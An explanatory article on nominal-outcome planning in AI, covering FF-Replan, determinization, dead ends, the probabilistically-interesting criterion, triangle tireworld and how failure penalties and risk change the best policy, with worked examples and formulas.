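# When an agent can plan on the most likely outcome: dead ends, risk and reward in shells, databases, finance and email

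## What is nominal-outcome planning?

In automated planning, a field of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and works out which actions an agent should take and in what order. In classical planning, the oldest and best developed branch, each action has exactly one result. In probabilistic planning, an action can have several possible results, each with some probability, and a good plan has to allow for them.

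Nominal-outcome planning treats the second kind of problem as if it were the first. The planner assumes that each action will have one outcome, usually the most likely or the intended one (the nominal outcome). If something else happens, it makes a new plan from the current state, which is called replanning. Robots with little computing power use this method, some agents built on language models do something close to it, and a planner of this kind won the field's first probabilistic planning competition. But the method fails badly on some problems, and much of the research on it is about predicting which ones.

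### States, actions, outcomes and policies

Suppose a robot arm has to put block A on top of block B. Each time the arm picks up or puts down a block, it drops the block onto the table with probability 0.25. That figure comes from a test problem in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005), the organizers' account of the 2004 contest.

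A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. The three that matter here are A on the table, A in the gripper, and A on B. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and its outcomes are the states it may lead to. Putting A down on B has two outcomes, "A on B" with probability 0.75 and "A on the table" with probability 0.25. These numbers are transition probabilities. According to the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Representation and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and colleagues, 2025), they are usually estimated from statistics of past observations. Each action also has a cost, say 1 per movement of the arm. The goal is the set of states in which the agent may stop.

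A classical plan for this task is a list of two actions, picking up A and then putting it on B, with no action for a slip. A policy covers slips because it gives an action for every state that may arise. Here, the policy is to pick up A if it is on the table and put it on B if it is in the gripper.

The standard mathematical form of such a task is the stochastic shortest-path problem. In the notation of Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, it consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ for arriving in $s'$ after doing $a$ in $s$, costs $C(s,a)$, a start state $s_0$ and a set of goal states $G$. Write $V^*(s)$ for the lowest expected total cost of getting from $s$ to a goal. It is zero at a goal, and everywhere else it satisfies the Bellman equation:

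$$V^*(s) = \min_{a}\Big[\,C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

For each action, the bracket adds the immediate cost to the probability-weighted average of the remaining cost. A policy that takes the action with the smallest total in every state is optimal.

Two equations give the arm's expected cost in movements. With A in the gripper, the cost is 1 + 0.25 × (cost from the table). With A on the table, it is 1 + 0.75 × (cost from the gripper) + 0.25 × (cost from the table). Solving them gives about 1.8 movements from the gripper and 3.1 from the table. Without slips the whole job would take two movements, so slips add a little over one movement on average, but they don't change what the arm should do in either state.

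### Dead ends

A dead end is a state from which the goal can no longer be reached. The blocks problem has none, because the arm can always pick up a dropped block. Another of the 2004 problems has dead ends because a car gets a flat tire on any move with probability 0.15, and a car with a flat and no spare can never move again. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) formally defines a dead end as a state from which no policy has a nonzero probability of reaching the goal.

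The textbook stochastic shortest-path problem rules out such states by requiring at least one policy that reaches the goal with certainty from every state. An agent in a dead end keeps accumulating cost without ever reaching the goal, so its expected cost is infinite. One infinite term in the Bellman equation makes the whole sum infinite. If every available policy carries some risk of a dead end, every policy has infinite expected cost, and the equation cannot rank them.

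Kolobov and colleagues propose two ways to handle failure. The first assigns it a finite penalty. A traveler with a concert ticket may sensibly take a cheap flight with a risky connection, because missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket. The second treats failure as infinitely bad, as it is for climbers on Everest. It finds the policies with the highest chance of success, then picks the one with the lowest cost. The two methods pick the same policy if the finite penalty is high enough, but someone still has to set that penalty.

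### Two ways to determinize

Determinization turns a problem with uncertain outcomes into one in which every action has exactly one outcome, so that a classical planner can solve it. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes two basic forms. Single-outcome determinization keeps only one outcome of each action, normally the most probable. All-outcomes determinization turns each outcome into a separate action, so the planner can choose among outcomes as if the agent controlled them.

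| Version of the problem | What the arm can do with A in the gripper |
|---|---|
| Original | Put down: A lands on B (0.75) or on the table (0.25) |
| Single-outcome | Put down: A lands on B |
| All-outcomes | Put down, first version: A lands on B. Put down, second version: A lands on the table |

Both forms replace the average in the Bellman equation with something simpler. If $n(s,a)$ is the nominal outcome of action $a$ in state $s$, the single-outcome version is

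$$V(s) = \min_{a}\big[\,C(s,a) + V(n(s,a))\big]$$

and the all-outcomes version takes the best case over everything that has a nonzero probability:

$$V(s) = \min_{a}\Big[\,C(s,a) + \min_{s':\,T(s' \mid s,a)>0} V(s')\Big]$$

All-outcomes determinization never overestimates the true cost, because the minimum over outcomes is never larger than their average. Single-outcome determinization can overestimate or underestimate it. In one competition problem, passengers board a plane through an action that succeeds with probability 1/20 on each try and otherwise changes nothing. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome, in which nothing changes, finds no plan, although repeating the action would eventually get everyone on board. The problem is easy with all-outcomes determinization.

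Because of that optimism, a plan may depend on luck. Moving a block from a stack to the table normally takes two actions, but a fumbled pick-up does it in one. Yoon and colleagues suspect that their planner was using fumbles as shortcuts, which sped up the search and probably made the plans less accurate. All-outcomes determinization does guarantee that the planner chooses an action only if it begins some sequence with a nonzero, though possibly tiny, chance of reaching the goal.

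Pineda and Zilberstein offer a middle ground. They divide each action's outcomes into primary ones, which the planner always considers, and exceptions, of which it allows for at most *k* in any one run. Single-outcome determinization is the case with one primary outcome per action and *k* = 0. With *k* = 1, the arm would start with a plan that covers one slip, and would need a new plan only if a later slip left it in a state the first plan did not cover.

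### How FF-Replan works

FF-Replan is the best-known nominal-outcome planner. The name comes from FF, a fast classical planner by Hoffmann and Nebel, around which Yoon, Fern and Givan wrapped a short loop:

1. **Determinize.** The program rewrites the problem once, before execution begins, and records which original action each rewritten action came from.
2. **Plan.** FF searches for a sequence of rewritten actions that leads from the current state to the goal.
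3. **Store.** The program simulates this sequence and saves every state along it in a table, together with the action planned for that state.
4. **Execute.** The agent looks up the current state and carries out the corresponding original action, with all its real uncertainty.
5. **Compare and replan.** The agent observes the new state. If it is a goal, the run is over. If the table has an entry for it, the agent goes back to step 4. If not, the assumed outcome did not occur, and the program returns to step 2 with the observed state as the new starting point.

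In the arm example with single-outcome determinization, FF returns the plan "pick up A, put A on B", and the lookup table now has entries for the states "A on the table" and "A in the gripper". If the block slips on its way to B, it lands on the table. That state already has an entry, so the arm picks the block up again without a second call to FF. The arm follows the optimal policy from the Bellman equation, even though FF's search used no probabilities.

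One even simpler version, from Röger and Keller's lecture slides *Planning and Optimization* (2018), calls the classical planner again after every action. They warn that in the worst case the agent can get stuck in a cycle.

The planner is fast mostly because it ignores most states and outcomes. Value iteration, the standard way to solve the Bellman equation, updates the value of every state repeatedly until the values stop changing, and the number of states in a block-stacking problem grows exponentially with the number of blocks. A classical planner uses heuristics to search only the states that seem to lie on the way to the goal. It also considers only one outcome for each action. Twenty actions with two outcomes each have about a million possible histories, and a nominal-outcome plan covers one of them. The agent plans for another only when it happens. The method therefore suits machines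 with little computing power. *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication (2025)*, a study of how people can tell a robot where objects probably are, uses FF-Replan with single-outcome determinization because a mobile robot has limited computing power.

### What the planner discards

Single-outcome determinization discards all but one outcome of each action, so the plan is the same whether a slip happens one time in four or one time in a thousand. All-outcomes determinization keeps every outcome but discards the probabilities, so the planner treats a near-certain success and a very unlikely one as equally good.

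Both forms also remove any reason to prepare for bad outcomes. In the determinized version of the flat-tire problem, the planner can always assume that the car arrives with four good tires, so the shortest plan never includes a detour to collect a spare. Replanning recovers some of the lost information, because each new plan starts from what really happened, but only after the fact. That is soon enough to recover from a dropped block, but no new plan can help a car that is already stranded without a spare.

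Planning on the most likely outcome also ignores the value of gathering information. *POrTAL* (Conway, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that has to bring a cup to the kitchen. The cup is on a desk with probability 0.8 and near the kitchen with probability 0.2. Its location is hidden state, a fact that affects the result but that the agent has not observed. FF-Replan assumes the cup is on the desk and sends the robot there. If the desk is empty, the robot has to come back, and it could have avoided the trip by looking at the kitchen table on the way out. The loss here is only some extra walking. *POrTAL* reports that its own planner, which samples many possible cup locations and plans for each, generally needs fewer steps.

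### The 2004 competition

The first international probabilistic planning competition took place in 2004 at a planning conference in Vancouver. Ten planners from seven groups faced twenty unseen problems, with fifteen minutes per problem to make thirty attempts. Most entries were solvers for Markov decision processes, the class of models that includes the stochastic shortest-path problem. The single-outcome version of FF-Replan won overall.

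Few people expected that result. The track was meant to encourage planners that reason about uncertainty, but the winner had removed the uncertainty before it started planning. Younes and colleagues had designed several of the problems specifically to defeat replanning. Yoon and colleagues wrote of their method's "strawman nature" and hoped that somebody would soon outperform it. But when they ran the all-outcomes version on the problems from the next competition, in 2006, it beat every official entrant.

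The organizers attributed FF-Replan's win to the choice of problems. Fourteen of the twenty were noisy versions of classical block-stacking and delivery tasks, where an agent whose action fails loses a little time and can try again. On the remaining six, FF-Replan did worse than most of its rivals. Younes and colleagues concluded that adding random failures to a deterministic problem was not enough to make it an interesting probabilistic one. So the win is good evidence that nominal-outcome planning handles failures when the agent can retry, but weak evidence about anything else. According to Röger and Keller, the winner of every probabilistic track up to 2018 used determinization, though from 2011 on it served as a quick estimate inside a larger search rather than as the whole method.

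### When does the discarded information matter?

Newer systems use the same shortcut in different ways. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that most decision-making methods built on language models do not explicitly account for chance in the environment. One of them, RAP, prompts a language model several times to predict the state that will follow an action, then continues from the most frequent answer. This is nearly single-outcome determinization, but it uses the frequency of the model's answers in place of known probabilities.

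Planners that learn to predict the future from video can plan on a nominal outcome that cannot occur. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. For an agent about to step onto thin ice, that average is a state somewhere between crossing and falling through.

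In their ice example, the direct path to the goal takes 10 steps and crosses the ice. With probability 0.5 the agent falls through and stays stuck until the episode ends at step 50, so this path averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps. A detour takes 20 steps, so it is better. If the chance of falling were 0.1 instead, the direct path would average 14 steps and beat the detour, even though the dead end is still there. The two routes break even at 0.25. An agent that assumes it will get across takes the ice at all three probabilities.

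A nominal-outcome planner can choose badly even when no action is irreversible. In a toy investment task from Deng and colleagues, one stock pays 0.9 for certain, and another pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The second stock's most likely payoff is higher, so the planner buys it and earns 0.6 on average rather than 0.9.

The right policy for the clumsy arm would be the same under almost any probabilities, but the right choice on the ice and in the stock purchase depends on them. Researchers call a problem probabilistically interesting when a planner that ignores the probabilities does worse than one that uses them. The practical difficulty is recognizing such a problem before the agent acts, so it helps to know which features make the probabilities matter.

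## When is a planning problem probabilistically interesting?

FF-Replan's results led some researchers to suggest that replanning might be all that probabilistic planning needed. In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, Little and Thiebaux (2007) responded with a test for identifying problems where ignoring the probabilities does harm. They presented it at a workshop on the planning competition at ICAPS, an international conference on automated planning. The workshop's web page, *International Planning Competition*, lists the adequacy of the existing test problems as a topic.

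### The three conditions

A blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, restates the test in informal terms. A problem passes if:

1. more than one path leads from the start to the goal;
2. at some point, the agent's choice of action changes how likely it is to end up on one path rather than another;
3. there is a dead end that the agent can avoid, but not trivially.

Suppose the only way to a village is a footbridge that collapses under one walker in ten. A collapse is a dead end, but every planner that finds a plan sends the walker over the bridge. Knowing the probability doesn't change the plan, because there is no other route.

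Having several paths doesn't make a problem probabilistically interesting if chance alone decides which one the agent takes. A ferry may land on the north or south bank depending on the current, and the road onward may be safe from one bank and dangerous from the other, but the passenger has no decision to make. A path has to include the agent's actions as well as the states along the way. Sliding down a rope and climbing down it slowly both lead from the roof to the ground, but they are different paths if one is safer.

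The condition about dead ends needs a more exact definition. A dead end is avoidable if, in some state, one action leads to it with a higher probability than another action does. It is non-trivially avoidable if that state lies on a path from the start to the goal and the agent still has some chance of success after either action. Write $P^*(s,a)$ for the highest probability of eventually reaching the goal after doing $a$ in $s$. If dead ends are the only way to fail, the condition requires a reachable state $s$ with two actions $a$ and $b$ such that

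$$0 < P^*(s,a) < P^*(s,b)$$

Both actions can work, but $b$ works more often.

A problem can fail this condition in three ways. It may have no dead ends, like the block-stacking problem, where the worst outcome is a dropped block. It may have dead ends that the agent can do nothing about, as when the only two roads to the village have the same risk of a landslide. Or the dead ends may be trivially avoidable. Someone on a cliff path can jump off, but jumping has no chance of reaching the village, so $P^*(s,a) = 0$. A determinized planner looks only for sequences that reach the goal, so it never includes the jump, even though it ignores probabilities.

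$P^*$ covers everything that follows an action, because the damage may come much later. *Action Schema Networks* (2017) tests planners on a pizza delivery problem with toll booths between the shop and the customer. Skipping a toll does no harm on the way out, but on the way back the operator of each unpaid booth tries to drop a barrier on the car and crushes it with probability 0.5. A driver who skips five tolls gets back to the shop about 3% of the time.

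The condition about dead ends makes the other two redundant. If two actions in the same state can both reach the goal, with different probabilities, then there are two paths and a choice between them. So in practice, a problem can be checked by looking for a state in which a risky action and a safer one could both succeed.

### The climber

Little and Thiebaux's simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the climber calls for help, someone nearby will certainly put the ladder back up. The climber can also try to get down without it, but has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. Suppose climbing down alone takes one step, while getting help takes two because the climber has to call and then use the ladder.

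For someone who wants to survive, the answer is obvious. Calling for help works with probability 1 and climbing alone with probability 0.6. Little and Thiebaux considered three ways of determinizing the problem, and only one of them leads to the right choice:

| Determinized version | Cost of climbing alone | Cost of getting help | Choice | Real chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome only | 1 | 2 | Climb | 0.6 |
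| All outcomes, each costing 1 | 1 | 2 | Climb | 0.6 |
| All outcomes, each costing −ln *p* | 0.51 | 0 | Get help | 1 |

If the planner keeps only the most likely outcome, climbing alone always succeeds in its model, so it chooses to climb because that is shorter than getting help. If it keeps all outcomes and counts each one as a single step, it can choose between "climb and land safely" and "climb and fall", and it picks the safe landing, which is again shorter than getting help. Replanning can't correct either mistake, because no plan can reach the goal after a fall.

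At a 49% risk of falling, both planners recommend climbing down. At 51%, falling becomes the most likely outcome, so climbing no longer leads down in the single-outcome planner's model, and it recommends calling for help instead. The all-outcomes planner would recommend climbing even at 99%.

### Turning probabilities into costs

The third version keeps the probabilities by converting them into costs. It works like ordinary all-outcomes determinization, except that an outcome with probability $p$ costs $-\ln p$. A certain outcome costs 0, and unlikely outcomes cost more. Adding up logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities:

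$$\sum_i -\ln p_i = -\ln \prod_i p_i$$

If each outcome in the determinized problem is weighted by the negative log of its probability, the path with the lowest total weight is the sequence of outcomes most likely to happen exactly as planned. For the climber, a safe landing has a weight of −ln 0.6 = 0.51, while both steps of getting help are certain and have a weight of 0.

This method evaluates one sequence at a time, so it can undervalue an action that can succeed in several ways. Suppose action A has two outcomes with probability 0.5 each, both of which lead to the goal. Action B reaches the goal with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to a dead end. A always succeeds, but each of its successful sequences has a negative log probability of −ln 0.5 = 0.69, compared with 0.51 for B's. The planner minimizes this value, so it picks B.

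A small change to the story turns the climber's problem into this one. Suppose two neighbors are in earshot, each equally likely to come first, and either would put up the ladder. Calling for help still works every time. But if the model records which neighbor came, the call has two outcomes, each with probability 0.5, and the planner recommends climbing down alone. The choice depends on how much irrelevant detail the model contains. A modeler could merge the two outcomes, but would first have to know that both lead to the goal equally well, and working that out is part of solving the problem.

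Actions that the agent can repeat cause the same problem. In the airplane problem from the last section, each attempt to board has a 5% chance of success and otherwise changes nothing, so a passenger who keeps trying is certain to board eventually. The method gives boarding a penalty of −ln 0.05 = 3.00. It gives a penalty of only 2.81 to a one-time gamble that succeeds 6% of the time and otherwise leads to a dead end, so the planner chooses the gamble.

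These errors build up along a route. If a safe route has ten steps, each with two harmless outcomes at 0.5, its most likely sequence of outcomes has a negative log probability of 6.93. A shortcut that works one time in a thousand has a value of 6.91, so the planner chooses the shortcut. Each further step of this kind on the safe route halves the lowest chance of success that the planner will accept in a shortcut. Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026), in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*, credit Little and Thiebaux with constructing a case in which following the most likely sequence is exponentially worse than the best policy. The ten-step route is a simple example of how such a gap can arise.

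One fix is to penalize an action for its risk rather than for the improbability of its outcome. Arief and colleagues do this in a version of their robot navigation method that has to respect a safety limit. They add a penalty proportional to −ln(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that the action ends in a collision. With this penalty, calling the neighbors adds nothing, because neither outcome is dangerous, and climbing alone adds 0.51. The planner makes the right choice in both versions of the story. But it still adds up penalties along one intended route, so the penalty alone doesn't account for dangers in places an accident might take the robot.

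### Triangle tireworld

The best-known test problem of this kind is triangle tireworld, also from Little and Thiebaux. Researchers still use it. For example, *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) tests a new planning method on it, among other problems.

A car has to drive from one corner of a triangular road network to another. In *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2024), each move has a 0.5 probability of causing a flat tire, the car can carry one spare at a time, and only certain locations have spares. A car with a flat and no spare can't move again.

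The short path runs directly between the two corners. The long path goes around the outside of the triangle, through the third corner. *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2017) describes the long path as the only one with spare tires at every location. A driver on it can replace any flat on the spot and is certain to arrive.

On any other route, the risk depends on the number of stops without spares. If the chance of a flat is $p$ per move and the car carries no spare, it gets through $m$ such stops with probability $(1-p)^m$. With one spare in the trunk it can survive a single flat, which raises the probability to $(1-p)^m + m\,p\,(1-p)^{m-1}$. The table gives both for the standard 0.5 and for a milder 0.2:

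| Stops without spares | Flat 0.2, no spare carried | Flat 0.2, one carried | Flat 0.5, no spare carried | Flat 0.5, one carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

On a small map, a driver who ignores the risk may often still reach the destination. On a large map, the short route is almost certain to fail, while the long route remains safe.

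An all-outcomes planner with equal costs plans as if no tire ever goes flat, so it takes the short route. Costs of −ln *p* don't help. With a 0.5 chance of a flat, each move costs 0.69 whether or not the tire survives, so the route with the fewest moves still has the lowest total cost. This method undervalues the long route because each step has two outcomes and both are harmless.

The single-outcome planner is harder to predict. When the chance of a flat is 0.2, it assumes there are no flats and takes the short way. At 0.5 both outcomes are equally likely, so its behavior depends on how the program breaks ties. Pineda and Zilberstein point out that planning for a flat on every move gives the optimal policy for triangle tireworld at any size, so the planner solves the problem perfectly if it happens to break ties that way. A car that always gets a flat needs a spare at every stop, and only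 the long way has them. If a tire survives, the car can continue along the same road.

### Are the conditions sufficient?

The blog post describes the three conditions as necessary and sufficient for a planner that determinizes to do worse than one that reasons about probabilities, but they aren't sufficient for every determinization. Triangle tireworld meets all three, yet a planner that assumes the right single outcome does just as well. The climber problem also meets them, and the −ln *p* version solves it.

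The conditions aren't sufficient for a particular planner either. They show that the probabilities could matter, but not that the planner will lose anything by ignoring them. If the ladder were already up and climbing down without it took three moves, the shortest route would also be the safest. The dead end would still be non-trivially avoidable, but all three planners in the climber table would use the ladder. A planner loses something only if its plan reaches the state where the choice arises and, with the probabilities dropped, it ranks the riskier action ahead of the safer one by cost.

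A better determinization can solve some of these problems. Always assuming the worst works for the climber and for triangle tireworld because both offer a completely safe option. But if a traveler has to cross one of two bridges, which collapse with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, assuming the worst leaves no plan. Pineda and Zilberstein try out determinizations on small versions of a problem, keep the one that performs best under the real probabilities, and use it on larger versions. This works if all sizes share the same structure, as in triangle tireworld, but the program still needs the probabilities to compare the candidates.

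Arief and colleagues go further and show that the right costs can make a determinized problem give exactly the optimal policy. They set the cost of each action to

$$w(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s') - V^*(n(s,a))$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the intended outcome. The last two terms are the average remaining cost from where the agent really ends up, minus the remaining cost from where it meant to go. The action's price therefore includes the expected damage from missing the target. When the planner adds $V^*(n(s,a))$, the cost of continuing from the intended outcome, the last term cancels and leaves the expression inside the Bellman equation. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm then finds the optimal policy, as long as none of these costs is negative. They turn negative only where accidents tend to leave the agent much better off than success would.

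In the climber's case, this requires a finite penalty for the fall. Arief and colleagues use a penalty of 80 for a collision in their warehouse simulation. With the same penalty for a fall, climbing alone has an expected cost of 1 + 0.4 × 80 = 33, while the cost of getting help remains 2. They conclude that the harm comes from counting only each action's immediate cost, not from determinization itself.

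The formula for the costs contains $V^*$, the solution to the original problem, so the program starts with a guess at $V^*$, computes the costs, runs the shortest-path algorithm, and uses the result to improve the guess. This requires knowing how often the robot slips. In simulation, the robot had seventeen times fewer collisions while learning than one that determinized in the usual way and replanned. The planner searched a graph in which every action has one outcome, but the costs in that graph already accounted for the probabilities.

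### Are the conditions necessary?

Suppose first that all that matters is reaching the goal, however long it takes. For an all-outcomes planner with finitely many states, a problem can then be probabilistically interesting only if it has a non-trivially avoidable dead end. Without one, all the actions in a state that could lead to the goal are equally likely to do so in the end, and the planner chooses only among those. It also doesn't loop forever. If its plans have at most $n$ steps and every outcome they rely on has a probability of at least $p$, each new plan has at least a $p^n$ chance of working from start to finish. An agent that can keep trying will therefore eventually complete a plan, unless it first hits a dead end that it could not have made less likely.

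However, a planner that keeps only the most likely outcome may find no plan even when there are no dead ends, as in the airplane problem.

The all-outcomes planner also loses its guarantee when time matters. Imagine a flight of ten icy steps where each attempt to climb one step has a 0.5 chance of sending the walker back to the bottom. A dry path to the same place takes 20 steps. The planner chooses the ice because it is shorter, and chooses it again after every fall. Reaching the top requires ten successes in a row, which takes 2,046 attempts on average. There is no dead end, so the walker eventually reaches the top, but it takes about a hundred times as long as the dry path.

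Conway and colleagues note that FF-Replan's solution doesn't improve with more computing time, so more time wouldn't help the walker. Their example of a robot that walks to an empty desk to look for a cup is a milder case of a planner losing time without reaching a dead end.

The icy steps do meet the criterion if there is a deadline. If the walker has to arrive within 20 steps, it always succeeds on the dry path but succeeds on the ice with a probability of only about 0.006. Running out of time is a dead end that the walker can avoid by choosing the dry path. So whether the same map meets the criterion can depend on whether the state includes the clock. A modeler who leaves the clock out may conclude that a problem has no dead ends when the agent has only one chance.

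The climber's best choice can also depend on the objective. The blog post distinguishes problems in which only reaching the goal counts from those in which future rewards lose value with each step, so the agent has a reason to hurry. Suppose that getting down is worth 1 and loses 5% of its value with every step. Climbing alone is then worth 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 on average, and getting help in two steps is worth about 0.90. But if help takes twelve steps, it is worth only 0.54, and climbing alone is better. A planner that ignored the risk of falling would then make the right choice under this objective, because the only penalty for a fall is the lost reward.

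## What is lost when an ignored outcome is costly but not fatal?

Little and Thiebaux's test checks for a dead end that the agent could have made less likely. But probabilities can also matter when every route leads to the goal, as with the icy steps, because an outcome the planner ignores may cause a large loss. This happens in a risk-reward trade-off, where the option with the better nominal outcome also has the worse possible losses.

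### The break-even probability

Suppose a delivery van can take two routes. Route A costs 5, but with probability $p$ a traffic jam makes the goods late and the company owes another 100. Route B always costs 8. The van arrives either way, so there is no dead end. A planner that assumes no jam compares 5 with 8 and takes A, whatever $p$ is.

The expected cost of A is $5 + 100p$, which equals 8 when $p$ is 0.03. So A is the right choice only if the risk of a jam is below 3%.

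| Chance of a jam | Expected cost of A | Cost of B | Average loss from always taking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 3% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 10% | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| 30% | 35 | 8 | 27 |

Replanning doesn't help, because by the time the planner learns about the jam, the company already owes the money. In general, if the risky option saves an amount $g$ when all goes well and costs an extra $L$ when it doesn't, it is worth taking only if

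$$p < \frac{g}{L}$$

Here $g$ is 3 and $L$ is 100. If late delivery cost 1,000, the limit would fall to 0.3%. The planner doesn't need to know $p$ exactly, only whether it is above or below the limit. Comparing averages assumes that the company can absorb its losses on bad days. A trader who bets too much can't make that assumption, because losses can ruin them.

More cautious determinizations make the opposite mistake. A planner that assumes the worst outcome always takes B. So does one that assigns each outcome a cost of −ln *p*, because only B's outcome is certain. At a 1% risk, both planners take B at a cost of 8, although A costs 6 on average.

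Pineda and Zilberstein measured this kind of loss on a simulated racetrack where the car could always still finish. The car tries to reach the finish line in as few moves as possible. It slips with probability 0.1 when it tries to change speed, and sometimes it accelerates in slightly the wrong direction. A planner that assumed the most likely outcome and replanned after each surprise took 19% to 35% more moves than the optimal policy, depending on where the finish line was. When the planner allowed for one surprise in advance, it took less than 4% more moves than the optimal policy, and planning was still many times faster than with the full model.

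All-outcomes determinization did much worse, with more than twice the optimal cost on three other tracks. The car has a small chance of speeding up in some direction even when the driver chooses not to accelerate, so the planner could choose never to accelerate and count on a lucky error at each step.

### Paid rescue in tireworld

The organizers of the 2004 competition wrote two versions of their flat-tire problem, one with dead ends and one without. *Tireworld* (Younes, 2005) compares the best strategy for each version with the strategy of a planner that ignores flats.

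In the version with dead ends, only arriving counts. The shortest route takes nine moves, and a driver who follows it without collecting spare tires arrives with probability 0.23. The best strategy is to make detours for spares, which may take seventeen moves but succeeds with probability just over 0.57.

In the other version, arriving earns 100, each ordinary action costs 1, and a stranded driver can call for roadside help at a cost of 100. The goal is now always reachable. The driver may also give up at any time, and that turns out to be better than calling for help. Paying 100 to earn 100 leaves nothing to cover the remaining moves. The best strategy is therefore the same as before:

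| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Collect spares, give up if stranded | just under 45 |
| Drive directly, give up if stranded | just over 22 |
| Drive directly, pay for every rescue | −29 |

The last figure, a loss of 29, comes from the expected number of rescues. A flat tire on arrival at the goal doesn't matter, so eight of the nine moves carry a risk of 0.15. That makes 1.2 rescues on average, which subtract 120 from the reward of 100. The nine moves subtract another 9.

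Removing the dead end didn't make it safe to ignore flats. A replanner that always continues until it reaches the goal does even worse than one that can get stuck, because it keeps calling for help, and each call subtracts as much reward as reaching the goal adds. The size of that penalty matters more than whether help is available. If the penalty were 20, the direct route would earn 100 − 9 − 24 = 67 on average, more than the best strategy earns when the penalty is 100.

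### Putting a price on failure

When there are dead ends, the best policy depends on how bad failure is. Besides the finite and infinite penalties for failure, Kolobov and colleagues consider the case in which the agent can avoid dead ends altogether, which makes three classes of problems:

| Class | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Avoidable dead ends | The lowest expected cost among policies that are certain to reach the goal |
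| Unavoidable dead ends, finite penalty | The lowest expected cost, including the penalty for failure |
| Unavoidable dead ends, infinite penalty | The highest probability of success, then the lowest cost over the successful runs |

They use "avoidable" more strictly than Little and Thiebaux, to mean that some policy is certain to avoid every dead end from the starting state, as in triangle tireworld. The 2004 version with dead ends belongs to one of the unavoidable classes, because even the best driver gets stranded in about two runs out of five.

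A finite penalty $D$ is less simple than it looks. Suppose failure costs 100, and in some state the only available action costs 2 and has a 1% chance of reaching the goal. The expected cost is 2 + 0.99 × 100 = 101. A state that still offers some hope is now more expensive than a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues solve this by letting the agent give up and pay $D$ in any state, which changes the Bellman equation to

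$$V(s) = \min\Big\{D,\; \min_a\Big[C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]\Big\}$$

Giving up is then one more action, so ordinary algorithms for stochastic shortest-path problems can solve the new problem. Tireworld with paid rescue works the same way, with $D$ equal to the 100 that a driver forfeits by giving up.

The size of the penalty can change the best policy. In an example by Kolobov and colleagues, a risky action costs 1 and is equally likely to reach the goal or a dead end, while a safe action costs 3 and always reaches the goal. If the penalty for a dead end is $D$, the risky action has an expected cost of $1 + 0.5D$. Not trying is best when the penalty is below 2, the risky action is best between 2 and 4, and the safe action is best above 4. At exactly 4, both actions have an expected cost of 3, although the safe one succeeds twice as often.

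The break-even calculation can also be solved for the penalty instead of the probability. If a safer option adds $g$ to the cost and raises the probability of success by $\delta$, it is worth taking when the penalty exceeds $g/\delta$. For the climber on the roof, getting help takes one extra step and removes a 40% risk, so it is worthwhile for any penalty above 2.5 steps. But if a precaution adds 10 to the cost and raises the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999, the penalty has to exceed about 11,000. With an infinite penalty, the agent takes every such precaution, however large $g$ is.

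Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to calculate in advance how large a finite penalty must be to give the same policies as an infinite one, but they think a large enough value is usually easy to guess. A penalty of 500 was enough on all 21 of their test problems, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. Solving the problems with this penalty was at least ten times faster than with the method for infinite penalties. A large finite penalty is therefore a practical way to put success first, but it gives the wrong answer if failure only means losing the price of a concert ticket.

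### Expected cost and probability of success

Maximizing the probability of success avoids the need to set a penalty, but it considers cost only when two policies are equally likely to succeed. In the van example, both routes always reach the destination, so the probability of success alone can't be used to choose between them, even if a jam costs a million.

A budget changes this. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, study problems in which each action uses up part of a fixed budget, and a run that overspends has failed. Suppose the chance of a jam is 1%:

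| Budget | Chance of success on A | Chance of success on B | Route with the higher chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.99 | 0 | A |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1 | B |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | Equal |

With a budget of 10, the jam is a dead end and the problem passes Little and Thiebaux's test, but with a budget of 200 the jam is only an expense. Given the same roads and probabilities, a large company that makes thousands of trips should take route A, which costs 6 on average, while a courier who has only 10 to spend and must not fail should take B.

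Steinmetz and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement: succeeding with at least a given probability. If the courier needs only a 95% chance of success, both routes are good enough, so the cheaper one becomes acceptable again. Similarly, a company testing its security may want to know whether an attacker could reach its customer data with a probability above 0.01.

### The value of the stochastic solution

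The van company's loss of 7 per trip is an example of a measure from stochastic programming, the branch of optimization that deals with uncertain quantities. Birge (1982), in *The value of the stochastic solution*, defined this measure as the potential benefit of solving the full problem instead of a version that replaces the uncertain quantities with their averages.

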